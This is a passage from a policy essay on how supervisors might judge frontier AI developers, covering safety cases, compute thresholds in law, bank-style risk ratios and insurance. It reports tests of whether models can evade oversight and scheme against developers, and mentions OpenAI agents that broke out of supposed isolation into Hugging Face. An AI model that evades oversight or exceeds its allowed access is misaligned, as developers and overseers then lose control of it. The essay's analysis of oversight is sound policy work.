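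In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published part of such a case, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They built five tests of whether a model could evade oversight and 11 of whether it understood its own circumstances. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming against its developer. None of the models they tested showed worrying ability. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and a developer would need a different one for a model that passed the tests.

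### What a supervisor could count

| Part of the case | What to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Margin below the threshold, compared with the measurement error | The threshold may be wrong |
| Doubts | Unresolved doubts that would defeat the top claim | Careful developers record more of them |
| Outside checks | Share of essential claims that outsiders tested themselves | Outsiders' access varies |
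| Age of evidence | Time and model changes since each test | Some changes matter much more than others |
| Conditions that void the case | Time taken to notice a breach | Developers may leave out important conditions |

A margin is of little use without the measurement error. If a model's measured time horizon is 10 hours but the true figure could be 2.3 times as high, it could be 23 hours, which would exceed a danger level of 20.

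A count of unresolved doubts might have prevented a well-known failure. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Counting them would have shown that the work was unfinished.

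But a developer can also keep the count of doubts low by not looking for them, just as it can keep its incident rate low by not searching its logs. As with incidents, a supervisor could test for this by planting errors in a copy of the safety case and counting how many the developer's reviewers find.

The share of claims that outsiders accept can also be misleading. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR identified five main claims in the February report. It agreed with four and was uncertain about one, but that one was an essential step in the argument. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

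METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of such automation. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish a 40% chance from a much smaller one.

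Outsiders also differ in how much they can examine. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. For the section on automated research, METR also saw extensive unpublished data. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A supervisor should therefore record separately which claims outsiders read, which they checked against the raw data and which they tested themselves.

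Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one.

Evidence can go out of date before the review is finished. The August report covered models as of July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5, 113 days after that date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and time horizons were doubling about every 110 days. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate analysis when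 it releases a significantly more capable model, but the company decides what counts as significant.

The last item in the table covers events that should make a developer withdraw its safety case. If the case depends on a filter, for example, it no longer holds once the filter is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February and later raised it to "low". An automatic check that the filter was running could have revealed the problem within a day. The time a developer takes to notice such a breach is probably the most useful number in the table, because it is easy to define and a supervisor can test it by arranging a harmless breach.

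### Why high confidence is hard to reach

Suppose a safety case depends on three claims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the developer's confidence that all three are true is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86%

If they aren't independent, the developer can add up the doubts:

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 85%

This is the lowest possible figure, reached when no two claims would ever be false together. Barrett and colleagues say both calculations assume independence, but the second holds regardless of how the claims are related.

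They applied the same arithmetic to the seven-day shutdown claim. For illustration, they gave its three supporting claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. They also assigned probabilities to four links in the argument, such as whether the evidence bears on the claim. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave 20% confidence in the shutdown claim. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a result below zero, which means only that this method guarantees no minimum confidence. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, and this is only one branch of the case. With 50 parts, it would need about 99.9% in each.

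These figures are much too weak to support a claim that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the case with three claims would put the chance at one in 100,000 a year if all three were true. There is a 14% chance that at least one is false, and suppose the chance of catastrophe would then be 1% a year. The overall chance is about 14 in 10,000, almost all of it from the possibility that a claim is false. Better tests that cut the one in 100,000 to one in a million would barely change the total. To get below one in 10,000, the developer would need separate evidence that the chance stays below about one in 1,600 even if a claim is false.

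The same problem arises when confidence is expressed in words instead of numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest in *Assurance 2.0* that 15 to 25 claims held with "high" confidence might combine to give only "medium" confidence. If "high" means 97%, the probability that 20 independent claims are all true is 54%. They also cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments. Graydon and Holloway found that the techniques could give implausible results, and that their inventors had usually tested them only on examples.

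The inputs are uncertain too. Barrett and colleagues tried using AI models in place of experts, as in the cyberattack risk models. This makes the estimates easier to repeat but not necessarily more accurate.

A developer can strengthen a safety case by giving several different arguments for the same claim, so that the claim can still hold if one argument fails. Barrett and colleagues suggest studying this, since their calculation assumed that every part of the case was necessary. The arguments would have to fail for different reasons, though, because three arguments that all depend on the model behaving honestly during tests are not much better than one.

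For now, the calculation is more useful for finding weak points than for deciding whether a model is safe. In the seven-day example, raising the 60% claim to 90% would increase overall confidence from 20% to 30%, while raising the 90% claim to 99% would increase it only to 22%. A supervisor could reasonably ask the developer to work on the 60% claim.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear evidence as support. Leveson proposed that engineers try to show that it is unsafe instead. The Nimrod case supports her criticism. Haddon-Cave found that many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had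 flown for 30 years.

The Opus 4.6 survey had a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic told employees on the form that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table with the most important question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but didn't contact those who had given reassuring answers. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it saw only summaries. Even without pressure, checking only the worrying answers is likely to make the result more reassuring.

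Leveson also objects that safety cases suit mature systems, whose designs change slowly and whose failures engineers understand. Frontier AI designs change quickly, and engineers understand their failures poorly. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of danger requires, but AI developers have no such standard and must decide for themselves when they have done enough.

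Supporters of safety cases have several answers to the charge of bias. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers whose job is to find flaws. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, much as a court hears both sides. A regulator can also refuse to accept a weak case, as in Britain, where an offshore operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

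Outside scrutiny has already uncovered a problem in an Anthropic report. Anthropic had stated that none of the 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved BAE's work without reading its reports. An outside challenger therefore needs enough time and access, and a reason to look for faults. Anthropic had the right to veto both METR's review of the February report and the misalignment review in October. It used neither veto, but a challenger who needs the company's permission to publish may still hold back.

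The replies are less convincing on immaturity. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases suit a fast-changing technology because developers can choose the best methods for each system instead of following rules that soon go out of date. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed checklist, but it doesn't supply the missing experience of how AI systems fail, and a challenger is no more likely than the developer to have that experience.

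### Comparing one firm with another

A bank with a capital ratio of 12% has more capital relative to its measured risks than one with 8%, even if the measurement is imperfect. Safety cases can't be compared even that roughly. Suppose developer A is 80% confident that its model gives attackers no significant help, and developer B is 95% confident that attackers using its model will cause less than $10 billion of damage a year. B reports more confidence, but in a much weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that any developer can raise its stated confidence by weakening its claim.

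Counts of doubts have a similar problem. One developer may list "monitoring might fail" as a single doubt, while another splits it into six. Anthropic concedes in its policy that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Supervisors could make safety cases more alike by prescribing the top claim and a minimum list of doubts that every developer must answer. They could then compare the age of the evidence, the time taken to notice a breach and the share of essential claims that outsiders had tested. These figures would show which developers could quickly find out that their safety case had failed, but they would not measure how dangerous a model is.

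Comparing a developer's safety case with its earlier ones is easier, provided the claims stay the same. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, one of which reworded the CB-2 weapons threshold. To tell whether the company's case had become stronger, a supervisor would have to ask for the new evidence to be judged against the old wording as well.

A supervisor can reject a safety case without comparing it with others. If the developer can't answer a doubt that would defeat the case's top claim, it hasn't shown that the model is safe, even if its competitors' cases are worse.

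## Compute thresholds and proposed capital-style ratios for AI developers

Legislators have already set legal thresholds for AI models based on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

These laws use compute only to decide which companies and models they cover. Some researchers and investors would go further and add size limits and ratios modeled on bank regulation, so that a higher figure would bring stricter controls.

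### Which models the laws cover

The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including with deliberate attacks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria for doing so, which include the model's size and the quality of its training data.

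The Commission can inspect these models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Under California's SB 53, compute from both the original training and any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model, counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework.

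*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same two figures for New York. An earlier version of the act identified large developers by compute, but legislators replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will write and enforce the detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

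The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but it has little to do with danger. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and no sales could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heavier duties.

### Two ways to count compute

Engineers can estimate training compute from the design of a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

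A supervisor can check that figure against the hardware. If the developer used 16,000 chips, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the training should have taken about 65 days. The supervisor could use electricity bills and cloud contracts to check whether it did.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists other reasons why compute is convenient for regulators. Large computing clusters are easy to detect, and only a few companies make the chips, so governments can keep particular buyers from getting them. Models have also tended to improve predictably with more training compute.

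A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when it can't yet have any test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to the main training run. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's threshold definitions every year, with a preference for ones that outsiders can verify.

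Compute therefore meets most of the conditions for a number that officials can enforce. The main condition it fails is that the number should rise and fall with the danger.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The requirement would fall to 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end of that range, and in less than seven months at the fast end.

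Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Another shortcut is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. California adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the original total, but its definition doesn't mention the compute that went into the larger model in distillation.

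The laws also leave out inference, the computation a model does when people use it. A model that solves a hard problem only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, though someone or something must be able to recognize the right answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that, with heavy inference, a developer might need only 10²⁴ operations of training to reach capabilities that would otherwise take 10²⁶. It found no compute threshold that counts inference.

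*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a score that combines the two:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the score gives training and inference compute equal weight, a model with a hundredth of another's training compute and a hundred times its inference compute gets the same score. But training compute is fixed when training ends, while users can choose how much inference to pay for. A supervisor could base the score on the largest amount of inference the developer sells. That wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because its users can run it for as long as they like.

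People disagree about whether the European threshold should go up or down. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In spring 2026, tens of models were about to pass it and the Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *The Closing Window*, by contrast, argues that a threshold must fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

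One side wants the threshold to cover only the leading developers, so it would have to rise as they use more compute. The other wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, which requires lowering the threshold as training gets more efficient, so a single threshold can't meet both aims for long.

There is also no agreed level at which training becomes too dangerous to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute limits. Those four would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

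### Size in banking and the 5% proposal

Bank regulators also give the largest firms extra attention, but they look at more than size. The Basel Committee scores big banks in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and business abroad. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for all large banks. A bank with shares of 4%, 3%, 3%, 3% and 2% averages 3%, which adds 1.5 percentage points to its required common-equity ratio.

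This score reflects how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. It can also miss a bank whose failure turns out to threaten the financial system. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, less than the $250 billion at which American law automatically applied stricter standards. When it failed, officials decided that the danger to the financial system justified protecting all its depositors.

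Greg Jensen, a chief investment officer at the hedge fund Bridgewater, wants similar oversight for the largest holders of AI computing power. He compared them to systemically important banks in an interview that Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* dates to September 17, 2026. Companies with more than about 5% of American or global capacity would get extra supervision. Yang's *Computing Power Has Become an Indispensable Basic Resource* reports that Jensen would also consider a cap on how much one company may hold.

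*Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that smoother adoption of AI could benefit Bridgewater's investments, though the firm acknowledges that its proposals would also apply to itself. Bridgewater also wants regulators to interview AI laboratory staff regularly about the risks of new models. Regulators would probably learn more from these interviews than from the 5% figure, and interviews are closer to what bank examiners do.

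The 5% rule would be simple, and it could cover no more than 19 companies in any one market. But a supervisor would have to decide who controls a chip that a cloud company owns and an AI developer rents. If only ownership counts, a developer that rents all its chips could train the most dangerous model in the world and have a share of zero. Shares also don't measure overall growth. If every company doubled its computing power, their shares would not change, even though all of them could train larger models.

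### Three measures modeled on bank capital

Mehta proposes a much more detailed system. It covers models that developers use inside their own companies, often before any public release, when few rules apply. The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, a rough indication of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute means effective training compute. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. An autonomy of 1 means the model can act as freely as the most independent system in the industry, with unrestricted tools and broad network access. A reach of 1 means it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely used model.

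Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how much time experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults:

Cumulative Red-Team Hours = the sum over all testers of hours × independence × access

The access weight is 1.0 for a tester who can see the model's internals, 0.7 for one who can fine-tune the model, 0.4 for one who can send it unusually many requests, and 0.2 for one with ordinary access. Independence also has a weight of up to 1.

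The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. A standard set of tests checks whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests, following its rules and using its tools with restraint.

Unlike bank capital, which is money, Mehta's "buffers" are mostly restrictions and extra work. High Compute-at-Risk would lead to stricter limits on networks and tools, and to more audits. Too few red-team hours or a low robustness score would also raise the requirements. The largest developers would face tougher company-wide rules regardless of any one model's score.

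The requirements would also tighten when the industry advances quickly, much as regulators can raise bank capital requirements when credit grows too fast. Officials would make the final decision based on recent growth in Compute-at-Risk across the biggest developers, benchmark trends and dangerous test results, and would explain it publicly. The controls could also tighten at once if a single result exceeded a preset threshold.

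### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary research agent called Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has broad access to tools and a long memory but can't release software by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). About 400 researchers use it, and it writes code that feeds into other products, so its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25).

Compute-at-Risk is therefore:

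3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so on this estimate Model X is below it. But Mehta uses the upper end of each range:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

That puts Model X in the top tier. The range for autonomy is wide because the developer disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools. If fuller disclosure reduced the upper ends to 0.75 and 0.20, the result would be 4.5 × 10²⁵ and the model would leave the top tier. This is useful because it gives developers a reason to disclose more.

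The red-team hours look impressive until the weights are applied:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of at least 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, because its behavior gets worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The developer would have to cut most of the model's outgoing network connections and stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit. The developer also couldn't give the model more users or tools, and would have to pay for more outside testing.

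To make up the 412-hour shortfall, the developer's own team would need to work about 1,370 more hours. The safety institute would need to work about 1,030 with its current access, or 412 if the developer let it examine the model's internals. The formula therefore rewards developers for giving independent testers better access.

### How much depends on judgment

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. If an assessor lowers the upper end of Model X's reach from 0.25 to 0.19, Compute-at-Risk falls to 4.8 × 10²⁵ and the model drops out of the top tier. The same test results might then be acceptable, because the requirements for 1,000 hours and a score of 0.75 apply to the top tier. Nobody has measured reach precisely enough to tell 0.19 from 0.25.

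*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission, also proposes a way to measure a model's reach. It considers risks such as bias, which matter more when many people use a model. But a model with 400 users could do a lot of harm too if it writes code for widely used products, and a count of its users would not reflect that.

Reach also depends on competitors, because it is measured relative to the most widely used model. If use of that model doubled, Model X's upper figure for reach would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and its Compute-at-Risk to 3.2 × 10²⁵, so it would leave the top tier without becoming safer. Mehta sees it as an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but such a scale doesn't fit well with a fixed boundary of 5 × 10²⁵.

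Multiplication can give very different dangers the same score. A widely used chatbot with little autonomy (0.1 × 0.9) scores the same as a highly autonomous agent inside one laboratory (0.9 × 0.1) if both took the same compute. Multiplication also gives a model in a sealed test environment a score near zero. Mehta would set a minimum reach for capable models and score them again when their access changes. The minimum matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, but their actual reach was much larger than intended.

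Even the compute figure involves judgment, because "effective" compute usually includes an adjustment for better training methods. If those methods improve by anywhere from 3 to 60 times a year, the adjustment for a single year could differ by a factor of 20.

The result for red-team hours depends heavily on the weight for independence. If the developer's own team had a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, Model X would have 1,008 hours and pass. Hours also measure effort rather than what the testers found. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and would discount hours spent repeating other people's tests.

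The robustness score depends on the mix of tests. Suppose Model X scores 0.95 on simple attacks and 0.29 on long tasks. An equal mix gives 0.62, as in the example. If 70% of the tests were simple attacks, Model X would score 0.75 and pass. A supervisor should therefore look at the two scores separately.

### Calibration and guards against gaming

Mehta presents all the weights, floors and tiers as illustrative, and expects pilot projects to calibrate them. In the test exercises he proposes, one team would simulate an incident such as the theft of a model while another responded. Organizers would record how quickly the defenders understood the problem, how long the intruder stayed inside and how many fixes the developer made.

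Such exercises could improve the response to an emergency, but they would provide little evidence of whether harm rises in proportion to compute × autonomy × reach. To test that, researchers would need harm records for models with different scores. No such records exist for catastrophes, so researchers could start with lesser events. For example, they could check whether agents with higher scores escape from test environments more often, and would need to change the formula if not.

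Mehta expects developers to game the measures and borrows several defenses from banking. Every assessor would score autonomy and reach from standard tables, which would limit how far a developer could lower its own score, as the output floor does for bank models. If a table gave a reach of 0.25 to any agent that writes code for other products, Model X's developer couldn't argue for 0.19. Developers would publish both their own figure and the standard one, and outside auditors could penalize serious misreporting.

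These rules would usefully make scores more consistent, but assessors who all followed the same table could still misjudge the danger. A developer could also lower its scores by dividing one agent into several, each with less reach, unless the rules combined the scores of models that work together.

### Money to pay for harm

Developers could also hold actual money, as banks do. A former bank trader has proposed a reserve equal to a percentage of the revenue from a model, with higher rates for models that outsiders can't verify. The illustrative rates are:

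| Type of model | Reserve as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Specialized, with over 80% of outputs formally verified | 1–3% |
| General, with thorough outside testing | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, with reasoning no one can verify | 20–35% or more |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that an output follows stated rules. A developer with $20 billion in revenue from an unverifiable model might have to hold $7 billion in reserve. If it qualified for the 10% rate, it would need only $2 billion. If keeping money in reserve instead of using it in the business costs 6% a year, the lower rate would save $300 million a year.

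The reserve only pays for harm after it happens, but the chance to save $300 million could make harm less likely if the developer has to make its model safer to qualify for the lower rate. If the developer can qualify by finding easier tests, the reserve may add very little safety. For most general models, no one can formally verify anything close to 80% of the outputs.

Revenue is also a weak measure of danger. A developer that cut its prices in half could halve its reserve even if people used the model just as much. An agent that a developer used only for its own research would earn no revenue and require no reserve, although such agents concern Mehta most.

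A $7 billion reserve would cover very little of the loss from a large enough disaster. At $13 million per death, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would cost $130 trillion, and the reserve would cover about 0.005% of that. It could cover all of the losses from a cyberattack that cost its victims $2 billion.

American nuclear operators have $500 million of insurance for each site and pool the cost of any larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care about safety at the others. But Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, so even this pool could leave most of the cost of a severe accident to someone else. An AI pool would also have fewer members to share the cost.

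### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers can price some AI failures, such as a chatbot giving customers the wrong refund terms, because these mistakes are fairly common, cost a limited amount and mostly happen independently of one another. An insurer can learn from past claims and cap its payouts.

Catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year. The expected annual cost is then between $50,000 and $5 million. An insurer could charge for the upper end and still sell the policy, because it can't lose more than $500 million. Its losses would have no such limit if it promised to pay for all the harm.

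Many customers may also make claims at once. If 10,000 businesses rely on the same model and each has $1 million of cover, one flaw could cost their insurers $10 billion. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies.

For now, insurers can sell limited cover for ordinary failures but have no reliable way to price a catastrophe. They could help prevent smaller harms by inspecting a developer's controls and charging less when those controls are good. Insurers don't pay for losses above the policy limit, so the price of a $500 million policy gives a developer no extra reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster.

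## How supervision can work without an agreed measure

A bank examiner can act on a problem without putting a number on it, unlike an insurer, who has to estimate the loss before setting a price. But examiners have ratios to start from, and an AI supervisor would have only the patchy indicators that developers and testers now produce, so it would have to rely much more on judgment.

American bank regulators spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about how far to trust examiners' judgment, and both sides produced evidence relevant to AI.

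### What examiners find inside a bank

Under the first Basel agreement, a bank's promise to lend carried a 50% risk weight if it lasted more than a year and no weight if it was shorter. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a $100 million credit line lasting 366 days required $4 million of capital, and one lasting 364 days required none. Banks soon wrote many credit lines lasting just under a year. The public couldn't see this, but Tarullo notes that two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw and reported it.

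Regulators now require capital for every committed credit line. Some banks have reportedly responded by offering lines that are "uncommitted" on paper but come with an informal assurance that the bank will lend. Banks don't formally report these lines, so supervisors can find them only by reading internal files and talking to staff.

A rule must be based on facts that an outsider can verify, such as the length of a credit line. Supervisors can also use things they observe but an outsider could not verify, a distinction Tarullo takes from the economists Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend. For example, an examiner may notice that nobody in a meeting will contradict the head of trading. No auditor could certify that, but it gives the examiner a good reason to check the trading limits next.

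Examiners can respond with a suggestion or a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that they expect the bank to fix. If that fails, the agency can issue a cease-and-desist order or fine the bank. It can also delay a merger, which tends to make managers fix problems quickly because deals are time-sensitive.

Examiners also give each bank confidential ratings, usually once a year. They call the system CAMELS after the six things they rate: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They grade each from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank a composite grade, which is not a simple average. Poor ratings raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and can mean it needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. Under a 1999 law, a bank also needs a composite of 1 or 2 before it can share an owner with an investment bank.

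This kind of discretion depends on powers held in reserve. *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025), Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta's history of American bank supervision, shows that early examiners relied on an implied threat of closure. They could tell an imprudent bank to change its ways even if it had broken no law, but, as Tarullo explains, federal officials could close the bank only if it had. Outside evaluators at an AI company today are in a weaker position because they can't close the company.

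### The dispute over management ratings

Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thinks examiners have spent too much time on procedures and paperwork. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) called for findings tied to "material financial risk" and for a management rating based on measurable factors. Examiners could still raise smaller matters as non-binding observations. Bowman also warned that the secrecy around examinations can shield abusive supervisors.

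Two of the three federal bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, wrote much of this into a binding rule in August 2026. Under OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve didn't join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026)).

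In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies coordinate their examinations, proposed the first broad revision of CAMELS in 30 years. Under the proposal (FFIEC 2026), examiners would no longer give management "special consideration" in the composite rating. They would generally rate management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness resulted in material financial risk. They would also stop assessing the management team's depth, succession plans and responsiveness to auditors and supervisors.

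Some people wanted to go further. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, argued that the management rating counts risks that examiners have already measured elsewhere (American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*). Banks pressed for tighter limits on downgrades and possibly for removing the management rating altogether (Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*).

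The FFIEC announced the final version of its revisions to the CAMELS rating system on December 4, 2026 and recommended that the agencies adopt it. OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC completes its own process, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who held Bowman's post until 2025, opposes this approach. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Barr (2025) argued that weak management usually shows up in unclear responsibilities and warnings that never reach the bank's leaders before it causes a shortage of capital or cash. Under the new standard, examiners might have to tolerate very poor controls against money laundering until the bank broke the law or examiners could show actual or likely financial harm. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS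 changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, likewise expects that regulators will miss future problems if they scrutinize management less.

### What the evidence supports on each side

Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank, and each has a point. Bowman says that unfocused supervision led examiners to overlook or play down the risks that destroyed the bank. The record partly supports this, since Tarullo found that supervisors had concentrated almost entirely on the bank's process for managing liquidity risk and paid too little attention to its actual liquidity.

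But there were also plain signs of bad management. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. When its models gave unfavorable results, it changed their assumptions and carried on as before. Supervisors were slow to act on the problems they did find. A narrower list of topics might have directed them to the bonds sooner, but it wouldn't have made them act faster. Under the May proposal, a long vacancy in a senior post would also count for less.

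Research supports Barr's side somewhat more. Barr cites a 2021 study by Gaul and Jones, published by the OCC, which found that the management rating has significant power to predict a bank's later risk and performance. The FFIEC also acknowledged research showing that current ratings are more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. These studies don't show that examiners have given management exactly the right weight. Ratings also affect the outcomes they predict, because banks lend less after a downgrade.

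The agencies found that management had been the most influential component of the composite between 2000 and 2025, particularly in recent years. A component that predicts trouble well should be influential, so this finding doesn't show that examiners gave management too much weight. To show they did, the agencies would need to find that banks marked down for management alone did no worse afterwards than similar banks with better marks.

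In their August rule, the OCC and FDIC rejected the claim that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial risk. They said commenters hadn't demonstrated the link and that it didn't match the agencies' own experience. The agencies may be right about many minor paperwork failures, but this is a weak answer to research on management ratings as a whole.

Replacing judgment with a "material financial risk" standard still leaves someone to decide what is material. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the term was legally ambiguous.

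Changing the definitions also makes ratings harder to compare over time. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve revised its separate ratings for the largest banking companies, a change that Barr likened to grade inflation. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets then counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Some of them may have improved, but it's impossible to tell from the headline figure how much of the rise came from better management and how much from easier grading.

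Barr's argument is stronger for AI. Even in banking, which has audited accounts and a long record of failures, judgment about managers adds information that the numbers lack. An AI supervisor who waited for measurable harm would often act only after a disaster. But Bowman's warning also applies. A developer can have an excellent safety policy and a dangerous model, so supervisors need to test the model themselves as well as review the developer's process for testing it.

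### Why missing measures favor discretion

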